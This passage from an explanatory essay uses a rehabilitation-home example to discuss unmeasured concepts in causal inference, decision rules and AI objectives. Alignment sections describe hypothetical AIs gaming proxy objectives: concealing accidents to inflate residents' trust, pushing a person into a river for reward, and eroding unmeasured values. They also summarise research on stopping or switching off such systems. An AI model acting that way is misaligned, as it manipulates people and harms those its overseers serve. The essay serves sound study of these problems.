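The same thing can happen in the home. Suppose the nurse is sure that half of the residents trust the staff, so a resident kept out of the class recovers with probability 0.55. The AI then observes whether the resident plays the radio, as half of them do, but nobody knows how playing it relates to trust. Perhaps all the residents who play it trust the staff, or none of them do. The resident's chance of recovery is now between 0.30 and 0.80, whether the radio is on or off.

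This could affect decisions. Suppose residents could move to another home, where they would recover with probability 0.50. Before checking the radio, a manager using maximin would keep a resident, since the probability of recovery in the current home is 0.55. After checking, she would compare 0.50 with a worst case of 0.30 and move the resident whether the radio was on or off, so she would have a reason not to check.

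Gong and Meng argue that the problem comes from a missing piece of the model. The 0.55 figure was an average over residents with and without the radio on, so calculating it did not require knowing how the radio relates to trust, as calculating a probability for someone with the radio on does. On this view, the wider range reflects ignorance that was already there. The manager can also avoid the reversal by choosing a policy for all residents before looking at their radios. If she keeps them all, 55% will recover, because any excess of trust in one group means an equal shortage in the other. The radio also does not change the nurse's advice about the class, which does not depend on trust.

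Dilation arises under the generalised Bayes rule, which updates every distribution in the set separately and gives the lowest and highest results. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, and find that one of the two can widen a range that the other narrows. Choosing an update rule therefore also takes judgement.

A more serious limitation of the generalised Bayes rule is that it cannot learn from complete ignorance. Suppose the AI allows any probability from 0 to 1 that a resident trusts the staff. No evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the range stays at 0 to 1 even if the resident leaves the door open and gives the staff a spare key. If the AI starts with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 instead, those two observations raise it to between 0.60 and 0.99, using the earlier rates for doors and keys. The analyst then has to justify excluding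 the extremes, and she needs to know how the evidence relates to trust.

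## Can evidence show whether the missing concept is noise or a confounder?

An analyst who treats trust as noise and one who treats it as a confounder disagree about a fact. The class raises the recovery rate by 20 points if nothing hidden influences both attendance and recovery, but lowers it by 10 points if the nurse is right. An analyst who leaves the influence of trust open takes neither side, but the answer would let her replace her range of −0.40 to +0.60 with a single number. None of the three can get that answer from the attendance records.

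### Two homes with identical records

Even an analyst who accepts that trust is a confounder can't tell from the records whether the class helps, as the earlier model in which it has no effect showed. *The Causal Description Gap* builds its many indistinguishable models out of small modules, each of which has two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. A hidden cause with four equally likely values determines both whether X happens and how Y responds to it. If X is the class and Y is recovery, each value describes a kind of resident. Every module comes in one of two versions, which we can picture as two homes:

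| | First home | Second home |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of residents stay away and | never recover | recover either way |
| A quarter stay away and | recover either way | recover only with the class |
| A quarter join and | recover only with the class | recover only with the class |
| A quarter join and | recover only without the class | never recover |

The two homes have the same diagram, and in both, half of the residents join the class, half of those who join recover, and half of those who stay away recover. But if the staff enrolled everybody, half of the residents would recover in the first home and three quarters in the second. If they enrolled nobody, half would recover in the first home and one quarter in the second. So the class has no average effect in the first home and an average effect of +0.50 in the second.

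More records from either home would only confirm that half of each group recovers. Someone who began by thinking the two versions equally likely would still think so, and any forecast between 0.50 and 0.75 that she made for compulsory enrolment would be wrong by 0.125 on average. The paper proves a similar limit for another family of models, in which we don't know which variables affect which. The average error there is at least 0.25, however large the sample.

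In the first home, an analyst who assumed independent noise would still get the right average effect, because the records show no difference between the two groups and the class makes none. A common cause can therefore exist without making the records misleading, and the manager only needs to know whether they are misleading.

The paper also shows that if each variable has its own independent noise, the records determine the result of every intervention, provided the diagram is known and every combination of values occurs. This is how the manager gets +0.20 from attendance records alone.

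### Experiments, instruments and negative controls

The staff can learn more if they do something other than watch who attends, or if they look at something other than recovery. The manager's equation and the nurse's model then predict different results:

| Difference between two groups | Trust is independent noise | The nurse is right |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery: assigned to the class by a coin flip, minus kept out | +0.20 | −0.10 |
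| Recovery: invited to the class by a coin flip, minus not invited | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Had given a spare key before the class existed: attenders, minus others | 0 | +0.30 |

The coin flip in the first row removes any confounding by trust. In a home with 100 residents, chance alone would move the measured difference by about 0.10 in a typical trial. The two predictions are 0.30 apart, so a single trial would usually distinguish them. Showing that the class does harm would take more residents, about 400 for an effect of −0.10 to be two standard errors from zero.

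Randomisation assumes that residents follow the coin's assignment and that being assigned doesn't itself alter their trust. Even then, the trial wouldn't be enough to determine exactly what share of residents the class harms. It would show that the share is at least 10%, since recoveries fall by that much. The records show only that it is at most 40%, because 40% of attenders failed to recover in the class and 40% of the others recovered without it. *The Causal Description Gap* constructs models that agree on the result of every experiment of this kind but disagree about what would have happened to the same individuals under a different treatment.

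If the staff can't compel anyone, they can use an instrument, a variable that changes who receives a treatment and has no other connection with the outcome, such as the invitation lottery from the previous section. The lottery raised attendance from 30% to 70%, and 48% of invited residents recovered, compared with 52% of the rest. Dividing the change in recovery by the change in attendance gives −0.04 / 0.40 = −0.10. This ratio is the effect of the class if the class affects everyone equally, as in the nurse's model. The two predictions differ by 0.12 in the lottery and 0.30 in the trial, so the lottery needs about six times as many residents to distinguish them equally well.

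*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for an instrument. It must be associated with the treatment, share no common cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the treatment. Researchers can test the first condition directly, but testing the others requires further assumptions. A coin flip rules out common causes, but it doesn't guarantee the last condition, known as the exclusion restriction. For example, a personal invitation from the nurse might win a resident's trust and so help them recover whether or not they attend. Many instruments in published research aren't randomly assigned. Economists have used the quarter of the year in which people were born to estimate how schooling affects wages, and restaurant prices to estimate how calories affect body weight. Critics have disputed the birth-quarter study.

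The last row of the table is a negative control, a comparison in which the treatment cannot have had any effect. If residents handed over their keys before the class existed, the class can't have influenced that decision. By the earlier rates, 50% of those who now attend had given a key, compared with 20% of the others, so the two groups must have differed before the class began. A negative control can also use a cause that shouldn't affect the outcome. Within the class, 65% of residents with open doors recovered, compared with 40% of those with shut doors. Unless an open door helps people recover, something else must connect open doors with recovery.

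A negative control requires less than the proxy method, which needed both the key and the door to work out the size of the effect. But the analyst has to assume that whatever drives the control also drives recovery. If sociable residents hand out keys and join classes, and sociability doesn't affect recovery, the estimate of +0.20 could still be right despite a real gap in keys. Finding no gap also proves little, unless she has reason to think that trust would have produced one.

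### What bail judges know

People claim to perceive missing concepts such as trust, so one can also ask whether their unrecorded knowledge improves their decisions. Economists have studied this among American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. The judge sees the defendant in court, while an algorithm has only the file. If what the judge notices affects who is released but is unrelated to who later misbehaves, it is independent noise in the release decision. If it is related to both, it is an unobserved confounder, and a model trained on the file alone will lead to wrong conclusions about the outcomes of past decisions.

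In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) built one model to predict what defendants would do if released and another to predict the judges' own decisions from recorded facts. This "predicted judge" leaves out the influence of anything unrecorded, so it should do worse than the real judges if the unrecorded facts were useful, but it did better. They concluded that inconsistency harmed the judges' decisions more than private information helped them. On balance, unrecorded influences such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance added noise.

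An average of this kind could hide judges who do know something. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) looked at individual judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that used a risk tool from 2016 to early 2020. The tool scored each defendant's risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, then recommended release or detention. Judges saw the scores and could override the recommendation. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

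The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Matching the release rate matters because a lenient judge might override the tool simply to release more people, which isn't evidence of skill. Any remaining difference in misconduct comes from whom she chose to release.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants whose files looked much the same, so the difference seems to come from how they used information outside the file. They also did better than a model built from their own decisions, whereas the less skilled judges did worse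 than models built from theirs.

In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

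The nine judges in ten may still perceive something real, because the study measures how well they use their information, and a judge can notice something relevant and give it the wrong weight. The less skilled judges, for example, put too much weight on out-of-state addresses and too little on aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. If a judge's overrides do worse than a coin flip, they are related to misconduct in the wrong direction, since independent noise would do as well as the coin. So a nurse whose judgements of trust made the AI's predictions worse might still be tracking trust.

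### Outcomes nobody sees

All of these figures depend on how the researchers dealt with missing outcomes. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the data show misconduct only among defendants whom judges released. The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, and to score it, the researchers needed to know how those defendants would have behaved. Comparing outcomes among released defendants alone would favour either the algorithm or the judges unless judges' decisions were unrelated to risk, and whether they were is the question at issue.

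One could leave the missing outcomes as free parameters. Angelova and her colleagues tried this by assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, then that every one would have offended. Under this approach, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

They obtained a narrower answer by using the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 70% see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 85% see it in 13%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group, including defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers repeated this at many risk scores to work out how the algorithm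 would have done at each judge's release rate.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same way as it is extended. Results were similar when the line was drawn in different ways, and when it was extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with bounds on the rest. The study also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law requires. A judge who pursued another goal would look unskilled. Results were similar for missed court dates and new arrests taken separately, and across groups of defendants by race, age and charge, so other goals are a less likely explanation for judges' apparent lack of skill, but still a possible one.

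An analyst in the rehabilitation home could run a simpler version of the study. The nurse would write down which residents she thinks trust the staff before anyone knows who will recover, and the analyst would check whether her ratings improve on the AI's predictions. Recovery can be observed whether or not a resident attends, so this would avoid the worst of the missing-data problem. If the ratings predict both attendance and recovery after controlling for the AI's own variables, that is good evidence that trust is not independent noise.

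### When the answer depends on how the staff intervene

When a variable lumps several things together, there may be no single answer even to whether it is confounded. The tests so far don't allow for this, because they assume that the class has one effect and that the only difficulty is finding it. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues show the problem in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (2024) with the example of two identical shops, each selling two products. The owners want to know how total sales affect revenue.

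Suppose the products cost 1 and 3 dollars, each sells 50 units on a typical day, and their sales vary independently by similar amounts. A typical day then brings 100 sales and 200 dollars. On days with 110 sales, the extra ten split evenly on average, so revenue averages 55 × 1 + 55 × 3 = 220 dollars.

Both owners now set total sales to 110. The first reproduces the mix of products sold on days when 110 items happen to sell. Her revenue averages 220 dollars, the same as in the records, so she concludes that nothing confounds sales and revenue. The second owner lets the cheap product sell as usual and advertises the expensive one until the total reaches 110. On average, he sells 50 cheap items and 60 expensive ones, for revenue of 50 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 230 dollars. This differs from the records, so he concludes that the relation is confounded. From his point of view, sales of the cheap product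 are the confounder, because they rise on busy days in the records but not when he intervenes.

The shops have the same customers, prices and records, and no hidden cause acts on either. The owners reach opposite conclusions because "set total sales to 110" describes many different actions.

Zhu and colleagues call the first owner's method a natural macro-intervention. An example is setting calories to 370 by drawing from the 370-calorie dishes that people actually order. They prove that under this kind of intervention, if the detailed cause and effect are unconfounded, the coarse ones are too. The result can be used without the detailed equations, as long as the detailed relation is known to be unconfounded.

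Even with this guarantee, the same coarse instruction has a different effect if customers' habits change, because the mix that goes with 110 sales changes too. Carrying out the instruction may also be impractical, since a retailer with thousands of kinds of shampoo would have to draw a sales target for each one at random and then meet it.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a promotion drives full-price sales and also brings in an extra 50 cents per item sold, so that it is a true common cause of sales and revenue. On days with 110 sales, revenue averages 220 + 55 = 275 dollars. An owner who pushes full-price sales to 110 without extending the promotion gets only the usual 50 dollars from the promotion. But if she sells an average of 52.5 units of the cheap product and 57.5 of the expensive one, full-price revenue is 225 dollars and the total is again 275. With the right amount of random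 variation, she could match the whole distribution of revenue. No mix of products would allow this if both had the same price.

Zhu and colleagues define confounding at the coarse level as a difference between the records and the intervention, so they would call the second relation unconfounded under her intervention. Someone who defines confounding as a hidden common cause would say the common cause is still there and she has offset it. Her records predict the effects of her own policy, but they may not predict the effects of anyone else's.

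### Instruments for a mixed treatment

The class could have the same problem. Suppose it is really two sessions, a hard one that lowers a resident's chance of recovery by 0.25 and a gentle one that raises it by 0.05. Volunteers split evenly between them, however much trust they have, so the average effect is again −0.10. A trial that keeps the even split will give −0.10, but one that sends everybody to the gentle session will give +0.05.

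An instrument makes this harder to notice because it determines the mix of sessions without anyone deciding on it. Even with a perfectly random lottery, the estimate depends on which session people attend. If three quarters of the residents who attend because of an invitation go to the gentle session, the estimate is 0.75 × 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.025. If three quarters go to the hard one, it is −0.175.

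Tsao and colleagues work out the general case for linear models in which researchers observe only the total of several components. The instrument's estimate is

β_IV = (β₁δ₁ + … + β_kδ_k) / (α₁δ₁ + … + α_kδ_k)

where β is each component's effect on the outcome, δ is the instrument's effect on that component, and α is the component's weight in the total. The estimate equals the effect of a policy in two main cases. Either every component has the same effect for its weight, so the mix is irrelevant, or the policy happens to move the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They regard the second case as contrived and the first as a strong assumption. In research on schooling and wages, it would mean that an extra year of kindergarten is worth as much as an extra year of high school.

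Otherwise the error has no limit. In one simulation, the instrument moves two components equally, but for each unit the policy adds to the total, it adds two units of the first component and removes one of the second. If the first component has an effect of −1 and the second an effect of +2, the policy's true effect is −4, but the instrument's estimate settles at +0.5 as the sample grows.

They also warn against waiting for the total to reach some value by itself and calling that a natural macro-intervention, because any confounding between the components and the outcome would remain. The intervention has to set the components independently of their usual causes, even if it uses the same mix as the records.

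Tsao and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed errors, data from a mixed treatment look exactly like data from a single treatment whose instrument also affects the outcome directly. A researcher who sees only the total therefore can't rule out a violation of the exclusion restriction. This weakens the lottery as a test of whether trust is noise. Suppose trust has no influence on attendance, and the records correctly show −0.10 for an even split between sessions. A lottery that mostly fills the gentle session would give −0.025, and an analyst who saw only "class" and "recovery" could mistake the gap for evidence of a confounder. The AI's door sensors would probably show which session each resident attended, so the analyst should check them before attributing the gap to trust.

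## Does the missing concept respond to the AI's actions?

Noise and unobserved confounders are both exogenous, so no action in the model can change them. If the nurse values trust for its own sake, an AI that treats trust as exogenous will count the same amount of it under every policy, so the value of trust cancels out when the AI compares two policies.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this and put it to good use. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their example is a controller for a mobile phone network that loses points for every user with a slow connection. News events and traffic accidents cause surges in demand, so much of the score has nothing to do with what the controller did. If the reward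 is the sum of a part that depends only on such outside factors and a part that actions can affect, the long-run value splits in the same way:

total value = value from outside factors + value that depends on actions

The first term is the same under every policy, so any policy that is best for the second term is best overall. Dropping the first term removes variation the controller cannot influence, which can let the controller learn much faster.

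The proof assumes that actions do not affect the outside factors and that the reward is the sum of its two parts. An outside factor that changes how well an action works stays in the second term. Trust would be such a factor if the class harmed trusting residents and helped distrusting ones. Dropping trust because of its own value is safe only if the staff's actions don't affect it.

### Locked doors or escorted walks

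Suppose some residents wander off and get hurt. The staff can lock the outside doors, or they can leave them open and take residents on escorted walks. The nurse's full model gives these probabilities for each resident:

| | Stays safe | Trusts the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Locked doors | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Escorted walks | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The nurse assigns a utility of 10 to a resident's safety and 2 to their trust. Locked doors have an expected utility of 10 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.2 = 9.9, and walks have 10 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.9 = 10.8, so she prefers walks.

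If the AI treats trust as exogenous, with half of the residents trusting the staff, it calculates a utility of 10.5 for locked doors and 10.0 for walks, so it recommends the locks. A better estimate of trust would not change the recommendation, because for any share p of trusting residents the utilities are 9.5 + 2p and 9.0 + 2p, and the locks stay ahead by 0.5. The difference would still be 0.5 if the AI were told that trust is worth 2,000 instead of 2.

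Treating trust as a confounder rather than as noise also makes no difference. If the analyst suspects confounding, she will allow for the fact that homes with locked doors may have had less trusting residents to begin with, which could bias the safety figures. But when she calculates what would happen if the staff chose each policy, p is the same under both policies. Even a perfect randomised trial of the two policies would not correct the ranking if it recorded only safety, because the results would be 0.95 and 0.90.

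Removing trust correctly avoids the error, because the policy is a cause of trust and so gains an arrow to utility. Let W be 1 for walks and 0 for locked doors, and let S be 1 if a resident stays safe. In the full model, T = 1 if U₁ < 0.2 + 0.7W. Substituting this into the nurse's utility gives:

utility = 10S + 2[U₁ < 0.2 + 0.7W]

The average is again 9.9 for locked doors and 10.8 for walks. So the AI doesn't need a variable for trust, as long as someone tells it how much each policy adds to utility apart from safety. The nurse could do this by scoring how each policy turned out overall.

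### When nobody knows how trust will respond

The analyst may not need exact figures. If trust has an unknown weight w, walks are better when 9.0 + 0.9w exceeds 9.5 + 0.2w, that is, when w is above 5/7, or about 0.71. She only needs to believe that trust is worth more than a fourteenth as much as safety. If she accepts the weight of 2 but doubts the nurse's figures for trust, walks are better as long as the share of trusting residents is more than 25 percentage points higher with walks than with locked doors.

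She might instead leave trust's response completely open, so that anywhere from none to all of the residents could trust the staff under either policy. Utility is then between 9.5 and 11.5 with locked doors and between 9.0 and 11.0 with walks. Both maximin and minimax regret choose the locks. Trust adds between 0 and 2 to the utility of either policy, so the difference in safety decides the choice, as it did when trust was exogenous, and she gives the same advice as someone who ignores trust.

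Knowing only the direction of the response can change this. Suppose the nurse is sure that trust would be no lower with walks than with locked doors, but can't say more:

| What the analyst knows | Worst utility, locks | Worst utility, walks | Largest regret, locks | Largest regret, walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about trust | 9.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Trust is no lower with walks | 9.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

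Under minimax regret, the analyst now chooses walks, because the most she could lose by choosing them is the difference in safety. Under maximin, she still chooses the locks, because the worst case for each policy is still that nobody trusts the staff. When she leaves a valued concept open, she should therefore at least ask the nurse whether each action would raise or lower it, and use a decision rule that can take the answer into account.

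### Holding trust fixed on purpose

We might also want the AI to treat trust as exogenous, because an AI that gets credit for trust may find bad ways to produce it. Suppose the staff could offer escorted walks and hide every accident from the other residents, so that everyone trusted them. By the nurse's formula, this would score 9.0 + 2.0 = 11.0, more than escorted walks without the concealment. An AI that held trust at 0.5 would give both versions 10.0 and have no reason to prefer the concealment.

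*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this idea for "delicate states", parts of the world that designers do not want an AI to use as a means to an end. In its simplest example, a person is standing on a short path beside a river. The AI can take a longer path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and take the short one. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person in. The proposed agent evaluates its actions as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the longer path. It can still respond if the person moves for some other reason.

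Holding trust at 0.5 removes the AI's incentive to manipulate trust, but also any incentive to protect it. The AI still chooses to lock the doors, although this leaves only a fifth of residents trusting the staff. The approach therefore suits a concept that the AI might exploit more than one it might damage by accident. Both are plausible for trust, so the staff would need another safeguard against policies that erode it.

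### Optimising without the missing attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an AI keeps improving the things it has been told about and ignores the rest. In their model, the world has L attributes, each with a lower bound, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so all of them draw on the same limited resources. The AI gets a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes, and improves it as far as it can.

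They first prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the AI could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise its score, so the final state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

This need not be bad for the person, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which the losses eventually become larger. For every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy will push utility below any level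 you name. Diminishing returns help to produce this situation, because each further gain in the proxy is worth less to the person while the sacrifices needed for it continue.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the AI maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first and later drops below where it started. The loss is limited here because the squares of negative amounts also count toward the limit of 100, whereas the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

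### Does trust compete for resources?

This applies to the home only if trust and safety draw on the same resources. If trust is exogenous, they don't, because nothing the AI does can convert trust into safety. An exogenous representation therefore rules out the situation the theorem describes. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out a similar contrast between Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's AI, which only changes the state of the world, and the people in Leonard Savage's decision theory, who are uncertain about that state but can't change it.

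The assumption fits well if building trust takes staff time. A nurse who stops to talk with residents has less time for safety checks, so an AI that schedules her hours to maximise safety will cut the conversations. The proof applies even if the AI has no variable for trust, because it depends on which trade-offs exist in the home, and the AI can exploit a trade-off by changing the schedule.

But trust might also make residents safer, since those who trust the staff may tell them when they feel unsteady. If this raised the safety figure for escorted walks to 0.96, an AI that optimized only for safety would choose walks, and trust would rise as a side effect. The constraint would then not have the form the theorem requires, because lowering trust would make safety harder to achieve.

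The home's losses are also limited, because safety and trust are probabilities and can't fall below zero. Any policy at least as safe as locked doors has a utility of at least 9.5, so an AI that pursues safety alone can lower the nurse's utility by at most 1.3 compared with walks. With only two policies to choose from, trust falls no lower than 0.2.

Neth makes a general objection of this kind. In one of his examples, a person values the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and the possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This leaves someone who started with 3 of each worse off, but someone who started with 2 of each slightly better off. Both cases meet the compactness condition, so meeting it is not enough to show that optimising the proxy does harm. He also thinks the condition is too strict,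 because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

He proposes a different test, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the home already offers escorted walks, trust passes, because perfect safety without any trust would score only 10, less than the present 10.8. If the home currently locks its doors, trust fails, because the same state would be slightly better than the present 9.9. Neth's test seems a better guide for the nurse than compactness, since she can apply it by asking whether she would accept a home where nobody trusted the staff in return for the best possible safety record. Like the original theorem, though, it covers only where optimisation ends up and doesn't show how soon things get worse.

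### Wrong weights and stronger optimisers

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that adding trust to the AI's objective may not solve the problem. They consider an AI that values every attribute a person values but trades them off differently. Such an AI ends up at a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that for every such state, however little the person likes it, some objective of this kind leads the AI there. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

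In the home, locked doors are better for safety and walks are better for trust, so either could score higher overall. An AI that gave trust a weight of 0.5 would score the locks at 9.6 and the walks at 9.45, so it would choose the locks even with accurate figures for trust. Cross and colleagues prove only that bad objectives exist, and they do not address how likely training is to produce one. How bad the outcome can be also depends on which combinations of attributes are possible.

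A more capable AI may do more damage with the same objective, because it finds policies nobody had considered. Suppose an AI discovers that confining residents to their rooms keeps them safe with probability 0.97 but destroys all trust. If its objective includes only safety, it will prefer this to the locks, and utility will fall from 9.9 to 9.7. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe once the AI is capable enough. Under these conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. They also note that most reported cases of an AI exploiting a flaw in its objective have been benign.

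Other work limits the pessimistic conclusion. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which optimising the proxy first becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from an existing policy under which the proxy and the true goal are correlated. The proxy score, minus a suitable penalty for departing from that policy, gives a guaranteed minimum for the improvement in the true goal. The guarantee can be too cautious to allow any progress, for instance when improvement requires an action that the existing policy never takes. The AI might therefore not recommend escorted walks to a home that had never tried them.

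### Remedies that need someone to notice trust

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the AI hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. If trust is omitted, the AI would have to hold constant something that its model does not track.

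Another remedy is to let people revise the objective as they go. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI objectives to commercial contracts, which can rarely cover every eventuality, so the parties may sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they know more. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, a person can replace the proxy or switch off the AI at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the worst case, the AI does great damage for a tiny gain before anyone can react, and the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore also assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only to free resources for one the proxy includes. Each step is then an improvement if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource and the AI changes the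 world slowly enough.

They also combine the two remedies. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that matter most and least per unit of resource, and the AI holds the others constant. Under their assumptions, this eventually reaches the best possible state. But as Neth objects, the person must be able to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and people usually use a proxy because they can't. If a concept is unmapped, the AI also has no way to compute it, so the nurse can't put trust into the AI's objective even if she realises that trust now matters most.

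Neth's own suggestion is less demanding. The AI optimises the best available proxy, and people stop it when things start getting worse. The nurse could do this without explaining trust to the AI, as long as she notices when residents begin to lose trust and the AI lets her intervene. She would also have to distinguish the effect of the locks from that of other events, such as several popular carers resigning in the same month. If safety improves on the day the staff lock the doors but trust declines over the following year, the early results will favour the locks.

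## What missing context does to values learned from human choices

The nurse stated her values as numbers, 10 for a resident's safety and 2 for their trust. Most people can't put figures on what they value, so AI developers usually infer values from choices. If something the AI doesn't record influences those choices, the inferred values can be wrong even when the AI predicts every effect of its actions correctly.

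### Fitting a reward to choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which scores answers, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The fit normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(a) is the reward of option a:

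P(a chosen over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula is equivalent to adding an independent random error to each reward and choosing the option with the higher total. It therefore assumes that people usually act on their preferences but make random errors, which is the same assumption the robots made about people who pushed them.

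Suppose a second rehabilitation home asks its residents to choose between two arrangements for morning care. Under A, whichever carer is free comes at eight o'clock. Under B, the same carer comes every day, but the time varies. The 60% of residents who trust the staff value A at 1 and B at 0, because they care only about punctuality. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10, because they hate being washed by someone they don't know.

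If all residents pick the option they value more, 60% choose A. An AI with no variable for trust fits a reward for A that is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the reward for B, and the formula predicts the 60% exactly. In the fitted model, every resident slightly prefers A, and those who chose B did so by chance. The AI would therefore give everyone A, for an average utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, whereas giving everyone B would yield 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.0.

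### Learned rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such an influence hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. It could be who is choosing, what day it is, or how the person understood the instructions. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This helps most users slightly but harms the poorer ones a lot.

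If people compare every pair of options equally often, the learned rewards provably rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. When the rewards best fit the choices, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with more wins therefore gets a higher reward, even if the people who chose it cared little.

With two options, the Borda count picks the majority's favourite. With three, it can reject an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Using numbers from one of their proofs, suppose residents are choosing an evening activity:

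| | Value to residents | Average utility | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Cards | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Film | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The residents who value cards at 1 are among those who don't care for music. Music beats both cards and the film by 60% to 40%. But cards beat the film by 90% to 10%, so their average win rate is (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65, higher than music's 0.60, and the learned reward puts cards first.

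The music lovers could change this by lying. If more than a sixth of them claimed to prefer the film to cards, cards would beat the film by less than 80% to 20%, and music would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues took the idea of this incentive to lie from voting theory, but did not test whether annotators act on it. One annotator among thousands would rarely change a ranking, but an organised group might.

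Ranking by Borda count can give the same order as ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens when hidden context adds a random amount to the utility of each option, independently and with the same distribution for all of them, provided the distribution meets a mild condition. A resident's passing whims might work like this, but trust does not, because it changes the value of a familiar carer much more than the value of punctuality. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count often gives extreme preferences less weight. This is bad for the residents who dread strangers, but it could be a safeguard if the people with the most extreme preferences wanted something dangerous.

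The figure of 4.0 for B also depends on comparing utilities between people. If a value of 10 for one resident is ten times as important as a value of 1 for another, B is much better. But if each resident scored the arrangements on a private scale, the analyst might rescale everyone's values to run from 0 to 1, and A would then average 0.6 and B 0.4. The analyst can't tell from the choices which comparison is right.

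### How much choices reveal about strength of preference

People who barely care which option they get probably choose less consistently than people who care a lot. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by having each person follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. In the second home, the 60% of residents who value A at 1 and B at 0 would then choose A with probability 0.73, while the others would almost always choose B. A would get 0.6 × 0.73 = 44% of the choices, so B would come first. A would come first only if the residents who slightly prefer it chose it more than five times in six.

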